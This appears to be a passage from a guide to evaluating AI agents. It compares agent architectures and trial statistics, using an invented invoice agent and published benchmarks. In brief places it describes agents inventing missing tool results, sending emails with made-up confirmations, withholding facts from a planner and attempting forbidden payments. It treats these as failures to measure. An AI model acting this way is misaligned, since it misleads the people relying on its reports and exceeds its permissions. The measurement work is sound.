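Suppose the supervisors stepped in during 25 of A's 100 runs and 10 of B's, and every intervention was needed. Reviewers then check 30 randomly chosen runs from the rest of each group and find one missed intervention among A's and six among B's. This scales to about 2.5 missed interventions in A's other 75 runs and 18 in B's other 90, so both configurations needed help in about 28 runs out of 100. The estimate is rough because the samples are small, but the team would have no good reason to prefer B for its lower count.

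## Which secondary metrics show the effect of an agent's architecture?

An agent's architecture is the way its harness divides the work among models, people and automatic checks. Agents with different architectures can complete the same share of tasks but differ widely in cost, delay and how they fail. A trial that compares architectures needs secondary metrics to measure these differences.

### Three ways to build the invoice agent

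In the simplest architecture, a single agent reads the invoices, compares them with the bank statement and writes the email. Everything it reads goes into one context window, so no information gets lost between agents. But the work can be slow, and nobody checks the agent's conclusions before it sends the email.

A second architecture has a planner that gives ten invoices to each of four sub-agents and combines their reports. This can save time, and each sub-agent has less to read. However, the planner receives only the reports. If a sub-agent finds that a supplier has changed its bank details but leaves this out of its report, the planner can't warn the manager. Two sub-agents may also do the same work, and the planner may copy a sub-agent's mistake into the email.

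A third architecture adds a checker, either a second model that reviews the work or a person who must approve certain actions. The checker may catch a wrong total or a forbidden payment but may also reject sound work, and every check takes time.

| Architecture | Failures it can reduce | Failures it can add | Metrics that show the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Lost information, duplicated work | Unchecked mistakes, slow work | Errors in the final output, time per run |
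| Planner with sub-agents | Delay, overloaded context | Lost information, repeated work, spreading errors | Facts kept at handover, repeated tool calls, planted errors that reach the output |
| Agent with a checker or approval step | Mistakes and forbidden actions that go through | Rejected sound work, waiting | Faults caught, sound work rejected, time spent on checks |

### Failures between agents

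*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents a widely used list of 14 kinds of failure in systems with several agents, based on a study of 150 trajectories with expert annotators. The failures fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. The annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.88). The full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks.

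Misalignment between agents made up 32.3% of the failures. Repeated steps made up 15.7% and withheld information 0.8%, according to a breakdown that also appears in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). Withheld information may be undercounted because an annotator can easily see a repeated step but has to work out what an agent knew and didn't pass on. Single agents can repeat steps too, and the dataset includes none for comparison, so it can't show which failures come from having several agents.

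Later work has found gaps in the list. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of the 14 failures, including repeated steps, depend on the agents sharing one process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. It adds other failures, such as an agent never discovering what another agent can do. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases from a forecasting experiment. In one, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and the majority suppressed a correct minority view. In the third, agents settled on a midpoint, which didn't clearly match any single entry on the list.

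These cases suggest that the same wrong answer can have different causes in different architectures. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most methods for tracing a failure to the responsible agent use the trajectory but not information about which agents could communicate with each other. A trial should therefore record the sender and recipient of every message.

### Measuring handovers, repeated work and checks

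To measure how much information is lost at handover, a team can plant a fact, such as a supplier's new bank details, in a file that only one sub-agent will read. Suppose the sub-agent finds the fact in 18 of 20 runs and reports it in 12, and the planner mentions it in the email in 11. The fact survived the handover in 12 of 18 runs, or 67%, so most of the losses happened in the sub-agent's reports. A single agent has no handover, so the two designs can be compared on how often the fact reaches the email, which here is 11 of 20 runs.

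The team can measure repeated work by counting tool calls that repeat an earlier successful call even though nothing has changed since. If four sub-agents make 50 calls to open 40 invoices that each need opening only once, 10 calls (20%) are repeats. A checker's calls belong in a separate count because reopening the bank statement is part of its job.

To see how errors spread, the team can put a wrong amount in one sub-agent's report and count how often that amount reaches the email. It can also test a checker with 20 faulty drafts and 20 sound ones. If the checker stops 16 of the faulty drafts and 3 of the sound ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false rejection rate is 15%.

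Multiplying the agent's mistake rate by the checker's miss rate is not a valid way to estimate uncaught mistakes when both run on the same model, because the checker may misread an invoice in the same way as the agent did. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 10% of runs and the checker misses 20% of planted faults. Multiplying gives uncaught mistakes in 2% of runs, but if the checker misses 70% of the agent's own mistakes, the figure is 7%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. Planted faults may therefore be easier for the checker to catch than real ones, so the team should also test it on mistakes from earlier runs.

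Pan and colleagues also cite evidence that, in some hierarchies with a central coordinator, passing work through more levels of delegation increased authorisation violations even when the system completed more tasks. A trial of such a system should break down unsafe action attempts by the number of handovers before each one.

### Google's comparison of five architectures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how much teams of agents help. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

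- independent agents, whose results a final step simply joins together,
- a centralised team, in which a coordinator assigns and reviews the work,
- a decentralised team, in which the agents discuss the task with one another,
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct discussion.

Every architecture had the same tools and prompts. The experiments covered nine models from three companies on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The table shows the best team on each of five benchmarks, with the change relative to the single agent's success rate.

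| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | −39.1% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Independent agents did worst on these tasks, at 17.0%, or 70% below the single agent. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. This average doesn't help in deciding how to build an invoice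 agent because it combines such different results.

Kim and colleagues define several measures of coordination, including these three:

overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

efficiency = S_team / (T_team / T_single)

error amplification = (1 − S_team) / (1 − S_single)

Here S is the share of tasks completed and T is the number of turns. The paper also describes overhead in messages and tokens, so a team that uses this measure should say which unit it means.

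Hybrid teams and the single agent had similar success rates, 45.2% and 46.6%, but hybrid teams took 6.15 times as many turns, an overhead of 515%. Efficiency, the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to the single agent, reflects this difference. It was 0.074 for hybrid teams (0.452 / 6.15) and 0.466 for the single agent.

Independent agents completed 37.0% of tasks, so their error amplification was 0.630 / 0.534, or 1.18, meaning that they failed 18% more often than the single agent. Kim and colleagues also estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the trajectories. This estimate is 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. Readers could easily misread the 17.2 as meaning that independent agents fail 17 times as often. The estimate had no significant link with success once the researchers took their other measures into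 account.

They combined their measures in a formula for predicting success. The formula explained 37.3% of the variation in results on configurations they had not used to fit it. A simpler version, based only on the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36.0%, so the coordination measures added very little. The full formula was also the worst of the four versions they compared by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra terms. It was more useful for choosing an architecture. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability.

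The office benchmark is also an obvious exception to two of their general conclusions, that extra agents tend to hurt when a single agent already succeeds more than 45% of the time and that tasks with many tools suffer most from coordination. It has the most tools (16) and a single-agent success rate of 62.9%, yet the decentralised team did slightly better than the single agent. A related finding, that overhead does more harm on tasks with many tools, was significant on four benchmarks but not on all six. The two other benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so their results are rough too.

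### Five harnesses with similar pass rates

*ShellBench* compares complete harnesses, each with its default tools. The average pass rates of the five harnesses were close, but their costs weren't.

| Harness | Mean pass rate | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 45.2% | $0.53 |
| Pi | 45.2% | $0.29 |
| Hermes | 45.1% | $0.33 |
| Codex | 45.0% | $0.32 |
| Claude Code | 42.9% | $0.51 |

The pass rates cover eleven models, but the costs cover ten because Koc and colleagues could not record token use for one model in Pi. They estimated the costs from list prices. The order of the first four harnesses means little, since Codex moved from fourth to first when the researchers removed the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information.

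In Claude Code, models made on average 59% more tool calls than their own averages across harnesses, and the three OpenAI models made 144% to 184% more. Claude Code used about 500,000 input tokens per run, compared with 192,000 in Pi. The median run took 1.31 minutes in Pi and 2.86 in OpenClaw. In this comparison, the harness with the most reading and rewriting had the lowest average pass rate, although extra tool calls can be worthwhile if they catch mistakes.

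Cost per passed run is the average cost of a run divided by the pass rate. In the OpenClaw harness, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.4% of its runs at $1.94 per run, or $3.11 per pass. In the Pi harness, it passed 65.3% at $0.60 per run, or $0.92 per pass. The pass rates differ by only about three points, so they don't show that each pass costs more than three times as much in OpenClaw as in Pi.

The share of runs that failed a safety criterion was 3.0 percentage points higher with the Claude Code harness than with Codex, but most of this gap came from runs that left no files. Among runs that left any files, the gap was 0.5 points.

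Koc and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in pass rates came from the model and how much from the harness. They squared each configuration's distance from the overall average and added up the results. Differences between the models' averages accounted for 95.7% of the total, and differences between the harnesses' averages for 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% came from particular combinations of model and harness, and from chance.

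The harness still matters, although differences between the eleven models dominate the total variation. The models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, and squaring gives such large differences extra weight. The five best models had closer averages, so the differences between them contributed less. Among these five, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%.

The harnesses' averages also varied more for these five models, with a range of 7.5 points instead of 2.4. Four of the five had their lowest pass rate with Claude Code, but four weaker models had their highest with it. These effects largely cancelled out over all eleven models.

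Even the 65.6% depends mostly on one model. Muse Wonder Full averaged 47.4%, more than 11 points below the next model. Without that model, the same calculation on the published pass rates attributes about 15% of the variation to the model and about 47% to the harness. Adding or removing a single weak model can therefore reverse which choice appears to matter more.

A company that has already chosen a model should look at that model's results instead. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of its runs in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code, a difference of 11.5 points. The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, because the harnesses have different prompts, tools and software. To find out whether a checker helps, a team has to add it to one harness and keep everything else the same.

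### Tool failures and reliability

An architecture that works well when every tool responds may fail when the email service times out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by causing tool faults with a probability of 20%. The score is the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1.

This ratio can favour a weak agent. If one architecture's success rate drops from 80% to 72%, its ratio is 0.90. If another's drops from 40% to 38%, its ratio is 0.95, although it completes about half as many tasks. The team should report both success rates beside the ratio. It should also check whether the agent honestly reported the failure when it couldn't recover, since an agent that invents the missing result may appear to have recovered.

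Fault recovery is part of robustness, one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measure with twelve metrics. Robustness also covers how well the agent copes with reworded instructions and changes in data format. Consistency is whether repeated runs give similar results by similar routes and at similar cost. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare but severe harm.

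Their formula for consistent outcomes is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. Suppose agents A and B each attempt five tasks five times. A always passes three tasks and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. B passes every task three times out of five, so its consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. Both succeed in 60% of runs, but the company could give A the three tasks it can do and keep the others for people. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so this metric means nothing without the success rate.

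Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench, a test of customer service, and barely at all on GAIA, which tests general assistants. Most models handled tool faults well, but many were sensitive to reworded instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

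The study used only one harness for each benchmark, so it doesn't show how architecture affects reliability. But its metrics are suitable for comparing architectures that use the same model. For example, adding automatic retries should raise the success rate under tool faults. If it doesn't, the retries are probably just adding delay.

Recovery from tool errors is easier to interpret when it is scored separately from task success. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, with completion making up 80% of the task score and recovery 20%, so a change in the total could come from either. It also grades every turn on four qualities, and checking results was the weakest across 21 models. That is a reason to try a separate checker, though the study doesn't show that one would help.

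### An approval step changes the counts

An approval step can make a model look safer without changing what it does. Suppose a version of the invoice agent may pay only approved suppliers. In 100 runs, it requests 60 payments, of which 10 are forbidden. The team then adds an approval step, and the model makes the same requests. The manager approves the 50 permitted payments and refuses 9 of the forbidden ones, but approves the other by mistake.

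| | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden payments requested | 10 | 10 |
| Forbidden payments blocked | 0 | 9 |
| Forbidden payments completed | 10 | 1 |
| Human interventions | 0 | 60 |

The first row shows that the model's choices were the same. A reader who saw only the completed payments would wrongly think the model had become 90% safer, or, from the interventions alone, that it had started to need constant help. The third row is still important, because the approval step prevented nine forbidden payments.

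The first row will be wrong if the team counts requests in the payment service's log. Refused requests never reach the payment service, so the log would show ten forbidden requests without the approval step and only one with it. The team should instead record every action at a point that all the architectures share, before anything can block it. For most agents, that point is where the model's tool call enters the harness.

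Xu describes an agent's loop in which the model proposes an action, a check validates it, and a tool executes it. If the log links these steps with one identifier, the team can see whether each request succeeded, failed because of a tool error, or was blocked, and whether software, a checking model or a person blocked it. Only a block by a person counts as an intervention.

In a system with several agents, the shared point for counting attempts is the tool call that would affect something outside the harness. If a planner tells a sub-agent to pay a supplier and the sub-agent calls the payment service, that counts as one attempt. If the sub-agent declines, there is no attempt, but the team should keep the planner's message because it shows that the planner proposed the payment.

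Some checkers review a plan before the agent makes any tool call. If the checker removes a forbidden payment from the plan, the log will show no attempt, even though the agent might have attempted the payment without the checker. To find out, the team can have the checker record its decision without changing the plan, while a dummy payment service rejects every request. The team can then see what the agent would have done and what the checker would have stopped.

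A refusal can also change how many further requests the agent makes, so the share of runs with a forbidden request is again the better figure to compare. An agent that knows a person will review its payments might also request risky ones more freely, and a log at the shared point would show this real change in behaviour.

The team should also count unsupported claims in both the first draft and the delivered version. If a checker deletes an invented confirmation from the email, the manager gets a better email even though the agent still made the claim.

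### Comparing architectures at equal budget

A planner with four sub-agents may succeed more often than a single agent simply because it uses more tokens. Suppose the planner passes 66 of 100 runs at $1.20 each, and a single agent passes 60 at $0.40. The team could spend the extra $0.80 per run on raising the single agent's reasoning effort or having it check its own work. If the single agent then passed 68 runs, the team would have no reason to buy the more complicated system.

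In *ShellBench*, reasoning effort sometimes affected the pass rate more than the harness did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of its runs at the lowest effort and 48.9% at the highest, a gain of 19.1 points, while its averages in the five harnesses differed by only 6.0 points. But Koc and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly worse with more effort, so the team should test whether more effort helps instead of assuming it does.

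Architectures with the same limit can use very different amounts of it. Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of iterations, yet report that hybrid teams took about six times as many turns as single agents. A single agent may stop early because it treats the task as finished. The plan should therefore set the same limit for every architecture, and the results should include how much each one used.

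The cost has to include every sub-agent, checker and retry, as well as the runs that failed. Delay needs its own figure, because sub-agents that work in parallel can finish sooner while using more tokens. Human time does too, because it isn't included in the token bill. If each of the 60 approvals takes one minute, the approval step takes an hour of human time per 100 runs.

If spending more on the single agent doesn't improve its results, the planner's higher success rate may still be worth paying for. Over 100 runs, the planner costs $80 more and passes six more tasks, or about $13 per extra success. That is a good price if someone needs half an hour to redo a failed reconciliation, but not if the manager can fix it in two minutes.

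## How many tasks and repeated runs does a comparison need?

If the old invoice agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 65, chance could produce the gap in two ways. The 100 tasks are a sample of the company's work, and a different 100 might have suited the old agent better. An agent can also pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, because language models generate text partly at random and a small early difference can lead to a different method.

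In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary when the same evaluation is repeated. They tested twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words), running each ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. A team that ran each agent once could easily mistake a chance gap of 2 or 3 points for progress.

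Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

### Standard errors with repeated runs

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the true one, if the team repeated the trial with new tasks and new runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the runs of each task first and then calculating the standard error from those averages:

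SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Here sᵢ is the share of runs that pass on task i, s̄ is the average of these shares, and n is the number of tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks three times each, passing 50 tasks every time, 10 twice, 10 once and 30 never. Its pass rate is 60%, with a standard error of 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 51% to 69%. Treating the 300 runs as 300 separate tasks would give a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), or 2.8 points, and make the interval much too narrow. Mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

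Repeating runs reduces only one of the two kinds of chance:

SE² = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

V_tasks is the variance in difficulty between tasks, V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. Increasing K shrinks only the second term, while increasing n shrinks both.

The results for GPT-6 Astra in *ShellBench* show how much this matters. Its pass rates for one run, at least one of three and all three imply a V_tasks of about 0.147 and a V_runs of about 0.088. The standard errors for an agent like this would be:

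| Trial | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 tasks, three runs each | 300 | 4.2 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | no limit | 3.8 points |
| 300 tasks, one run each | 300 | 2.8 points |

Running 300 tasks once gives more precision than running 100 tasks any number of times, unless the trial includes every task the agent will face. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published. In that case only the variation between runs matters, but few companies know in advance every invoice their agent will process.

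### Tasks that resemble each other

The formulas also assume that the tasks are independent. If 100 invoice tasks come from the books of only 10 clients, an agent that misreads one client's layout may fail all ten of that client's tasks. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 100 tasks give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

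Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions on real results. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks, 20 from each of two software projects, gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. On a set of school maths problems, variants of the same template were so alike that the typical error rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points when 100 problems were drawn from 10 templates rather than 100.

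Grouping the standard error by client instead of by task corrects for this, but only if there are enough clients. In Qiu's test, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% with two software projects. A team does better to write a few tasks for each of many clients. If it can't, it can estimate ρ from earlier results. Ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench were enough to predict the extra error of a typical new one to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

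### The sample size for a five-point gain

Power is the chance that a trial will detect a real difference of a given size. Most plans aim for 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive, which correspond to the multipliers 0.84 and 1.96. If each agent gets its own set of tasks, the number of tasks needed per agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates and δ is the difference between them. For a rise from 60% to 65%, this gives

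n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470,

or nearly 3,000 tasks in total.

A comparison needs far fewer tasks when both agents attempt the same ones, because a hard task then lowers both scores instead of just one. In *UserSWE* (2026), eleven coding agents attempted the same 72 tasks. Average scores varied much more between tasks (standard deviation 0.283) than between agents (0.073), so if the agents had been given different tasks, a weaker agent with easier tasks could have outscored a stronger one.

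In a paired comparison, only the tasks with different outcomes affect the result. If d is their share of all tasks,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

With d at 15%, n is 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460 tasks. In a typical result, the new agent alone would pass 46 of them and the old agent alone would pass 23. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. This is the p-value from McNemar's test, and p-values below 5% usually count as significant.

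But many pairs of agents would probably differ on more than 15% of tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, which fits many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. At 60% success this is 0.24, so the agents would differ on about 24% of tasks and the trial would need about 750 tasks. Based on the *ShellBench* figures, even two runs of an unchanged GPT-6 Astra would differ on nearly 18% of tasks.

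Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison, because most of the remaining variation is between runs. Wang found this on most benchmarks. Suppose that 0.175 of the 0.24 comes from the two agents' runs and 0.065 from tasks that suit one agent better than the other. Miller's formula for repeated runs then gives these sample sizes:

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
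| 1 | 750 | 750 |
| 3 | 390 | 1,170 |
| 10 | 260 | 2,600 |
| Unlimited | 200 | no limit |

Running each task three times nearly halves the number of tasks needed but adds about 400 runs per agent. This is a good trade if an expert has to write each task and a run costs a dollar. With fewer than about 200 tasks, though, even unlimited runs would not give 80% power.

Some published sample sizes leave out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. A calculation based only on variation between runs gives the same numbers, so they apply to whether an agent improved on the benchmark's 500 tasks. A claim about other coding work would need more evidence.

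The inputs to these formulas are guesses until a team has data. A pilot that runs both agents two or three times on 50 tasks gives a rough estimate of d and of the variation between runs. If the team changes either agent after seeing the pilot results, it should use new tasks for the trial.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs of the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a task has m runs and c of them pass, the estimates for that task are

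pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 passes in 5 runs, for example, there are 10 possible pairs of runs. Nine pairs contain at least one pass and three contain two, so pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3. The overall score is the average across tasks.

In *ShellBench*, Koc and colleagues report an average success rate of 44.4% for one run, 61.2% for at least one success in three runs and 28.2% for success in all three (pass^3). Cubing 44.4% gives 8.8%, less than a third of the reported pass^3. The cube is too low because agents pass some tasks nearly always and others almost never, while cubing assumes that every task has a 44.4% chance of success. For example, an agent that always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest has a pass rate and a pass^3 of 50%, but the cube of its pass rate is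 12.5%.

The *ShellBench* averages also combine strong and weak configurations, which widens the gap. But the gap remains for GPT-6 Astra alone, which passed all three runs 48.8% of the time, while cubing its single-run rate gives 24.4%. The cube estimates how often an agent would pass three different tasks picked at random, rather than the same task three times.

Pass@k suits work where someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the rest, such as code with reliable tests. It is misleading for the invoice agent, because the finance manager would have to reconcile the invoices herself to know which of three spreadsheets was right. Three attempts also give the agent three chances to make a forbidden payment. Pass^k suits a job that recurs in much the same form and must succeed every time, such as a monthly reconciliation. The single-run success rate best predicts how many of next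 month's varied tasks the agent will complete, so it is usually the right primary metric.

An agent's success rate can vary widely depending on how repeated runs are counted. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. The model might be useful to a developer who could test every patch, but not to someone who needed it to succeed on every run.

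### Testing the secondary metrics

Testing several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, so the plan should also state how the team will test the secondary metrics. Teams commonly test them only if the primary metric succeeds, and then use one of two methods.

With a fixed order, the team ranks the metrics before the trial and tests each in turn at the 5% significance level, stopping at the first one that isn't significant. This keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, because the first metric with no real effect has only a 5% chance of passing, and testing ends if it fails.

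Holm's correction doesn't require the team to rank the metrics in advance. Instead, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four metrics, it compares the smallest with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, then 5%/2 and 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The table applies both methods to the same imaginary results, with the metrics in their planned order.

| Metric | p-value | Fixed order | Holm's correction |
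|---|---|---|---|
| Material unsupported claims | 0.015 | Significant | Significant (limit 0.0167) |
| Human minutes per accepted deliverable | 0.030 | Significant | Not significant (limit 0.025) |
| Time per run | 0.200 | Not significant | Not tested |
| Repeated tool calls | 0.004 | Not tested | Significant (limit 0.0125) |

The fixed order is better when the team clearly cares more about some metrics than others, and it detects smaller effects in the metrics at the top. But if one metric fails its significance test, the metrics below it can't be tested, as happened to repeated tool calls here. Holm's correction is safer when nobody can defend a particular order. Under either method, the team can consider evidence of harm in a metric even if the procedure stops before reaching it.

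Exploratory metrics should be reported with confidence intervals, but no conclusions should be drawn from them. *Operon-S1* (2026), a study of biomedical agents, labels as exploratory every comparison that its hypotheses did not name. A company could still report that its agent's tool calls fell by, say, 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 21%. On average, one in 20 such intervals will miss the true value.

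### Showing that a change does no harm

Teams often want to know whether a cheaper agent is nearly as good as the current one, which an ordinary significance test can't show. Suppose the cheaper agent scores 2 points lower on 50 tasks, and the two agents get different results on 20% of them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +10 points, so the difference is not significant, but the cheaper agent could still be 14 points worse.

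A non-inferiority test starts from a margin, the largest worsening the team declared acceptable before the trial. The new agent meets this standard if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above that limit. Suppose the old agent and a cheaper new one attempt the same 600 tasks. The old agent passes 360 (60%) and the new one passes 354 (59%). The old agent alone passes 63 tasks and the new one alone passes 57, so their results differ on 120 tasks, or 20%.

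SE = √[(0.20 − 0.01²) / 600] = 1.8 points

The interval is −1.0 ± 3.6 points, or −4.6 to +2.6. The cheaper agent is therefore non-inferior with a margin of 5 points, but the trial is inconclusive with a margin of 3 because the interval includes values on both sides of −3.

*HALT* (2026) tests rules for ending an agent's search early. In one of its comparisons, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +0.8. Because the interval includes zero, a test for a difference would not have found a significant one. But the study had set a margin of 2 points, and the result failed because the interval included losses larger than that.

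Medicine has long used this method. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 points, and the main result was a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval, which makes the margin easier to meet, so an agent trial's plan should state which interval it will use.

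The margin should be based on how large a loss users can tolerate. *Operon-S1* instead bases it on how much the baseline agent varied between repeated rounds, so a noisier benchmark permits a larger loss. Losses within the margin can also add up. If each of five updates is 4 points worse than the version before it and passes with a margin of 5, the agent ends up 20 points worse than the original. Also comparing each update with the original would reveal the cumulative loss.

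Smaller non-inferiority margins require more tasks. If two agents are equally good and differ on 24% of tasks, a 5-point margin requires about 750 tasks and a 2-point margin about 4,700. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions by searching, could use a 2-point margin because it had 2,911 short questions. *Stateful CARS* (2026) had 15 customer-service tasks, each run in six variants, and could not show non-inferiority even with a 10-point margin. It estimated that it would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks.

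### When experts can write only a hundred tasks

A set of 750 tasks may cost more than many teams can afford. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 each. At that price, 750 tasks would cost about $3 million. A hundred realistic tasks may also be more useful to a buyer than a thousand artificial ones.

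Small task sets also make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If an agent passes all 20 of its tasks, this method gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single agent with independent tasks, and Bayesian methods for paired or grouped tasks.

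Pairing is the first option when running more tasks would be too expensive, since it needs no extra tasks. Some changes to an agent allow an even closer comparison. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested rules that stop a coding agent once its own tests have passed. Because such a rule only cuts a run short, the paper could compare each finished run with a shortened version of itself. Comparing separate runs would have taken 4 to 60 times as many tasks to give an equally precise result. This method doesn't work for a new prompt or model, which would change what the agent does from the start.

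Sequential tests let a team stop early when the difference is large. With an ordinary 5% test, checking the results at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. Requiring a p-value below about 1.6% at each check brings it back to 5%. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which evaluates agents in games, uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the team checks them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian stopping rules, which assume that the tasks come from a well-defined population and appear in random order. Stopping early saves runs, but it saves experts' time only if they write the tasks in batches during the trial.

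The most dependable approach is to claim only large differences. With 100 shared tasks, one run each and the same variances as before, a trial has 80% power to detect a difference of 2.80 × √(0.24 / 100), or about 14 percentage points. Three runs per task lower this to about 10 points. Such a trial can show that a new agent is far better or worse than an old product, which may be all a buyer needs when replacing it. If two agents are too similar for the trial to show which is better, the team should choose between them based on cost or speed.

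This limit applies even to trials with many runs if they have few tasks. *ShellBench* ran each fully tested model 45 times on each of its 100 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion 11.1 percentage points more often than GPT-6 Astra, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.1 points. This is clear evidence of a difference, but the interval is almost 10 points wide. If the intervals for pass rates are similarly wide, the 1.1-point gap between the three leading models is too small to show which would do best on new tasks.

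## How do the metrics combine into a release decision?

A new version of an agent often improves on some metrics and gets worse on others, so the team needs a rule for deciding whether to release it. Different rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same data. In this invented trial, the current invoice agent and its proposed replacement each attempt the same 400 tasks once.

| | Current agent | Candidate | Difference in points (95% interval) |
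|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 62% | 67% | +5 (+1 to +9) |
| Tasks with a material unsupported claim | 12% | 11% | −1 (−4.5 to +2.5) |
| Runs with an unsafe action attempt | 1% | 3% | +2 (0 to +4) |
| Tasks with an intervention | 30% | 18% | −12 (−17 to −7) |

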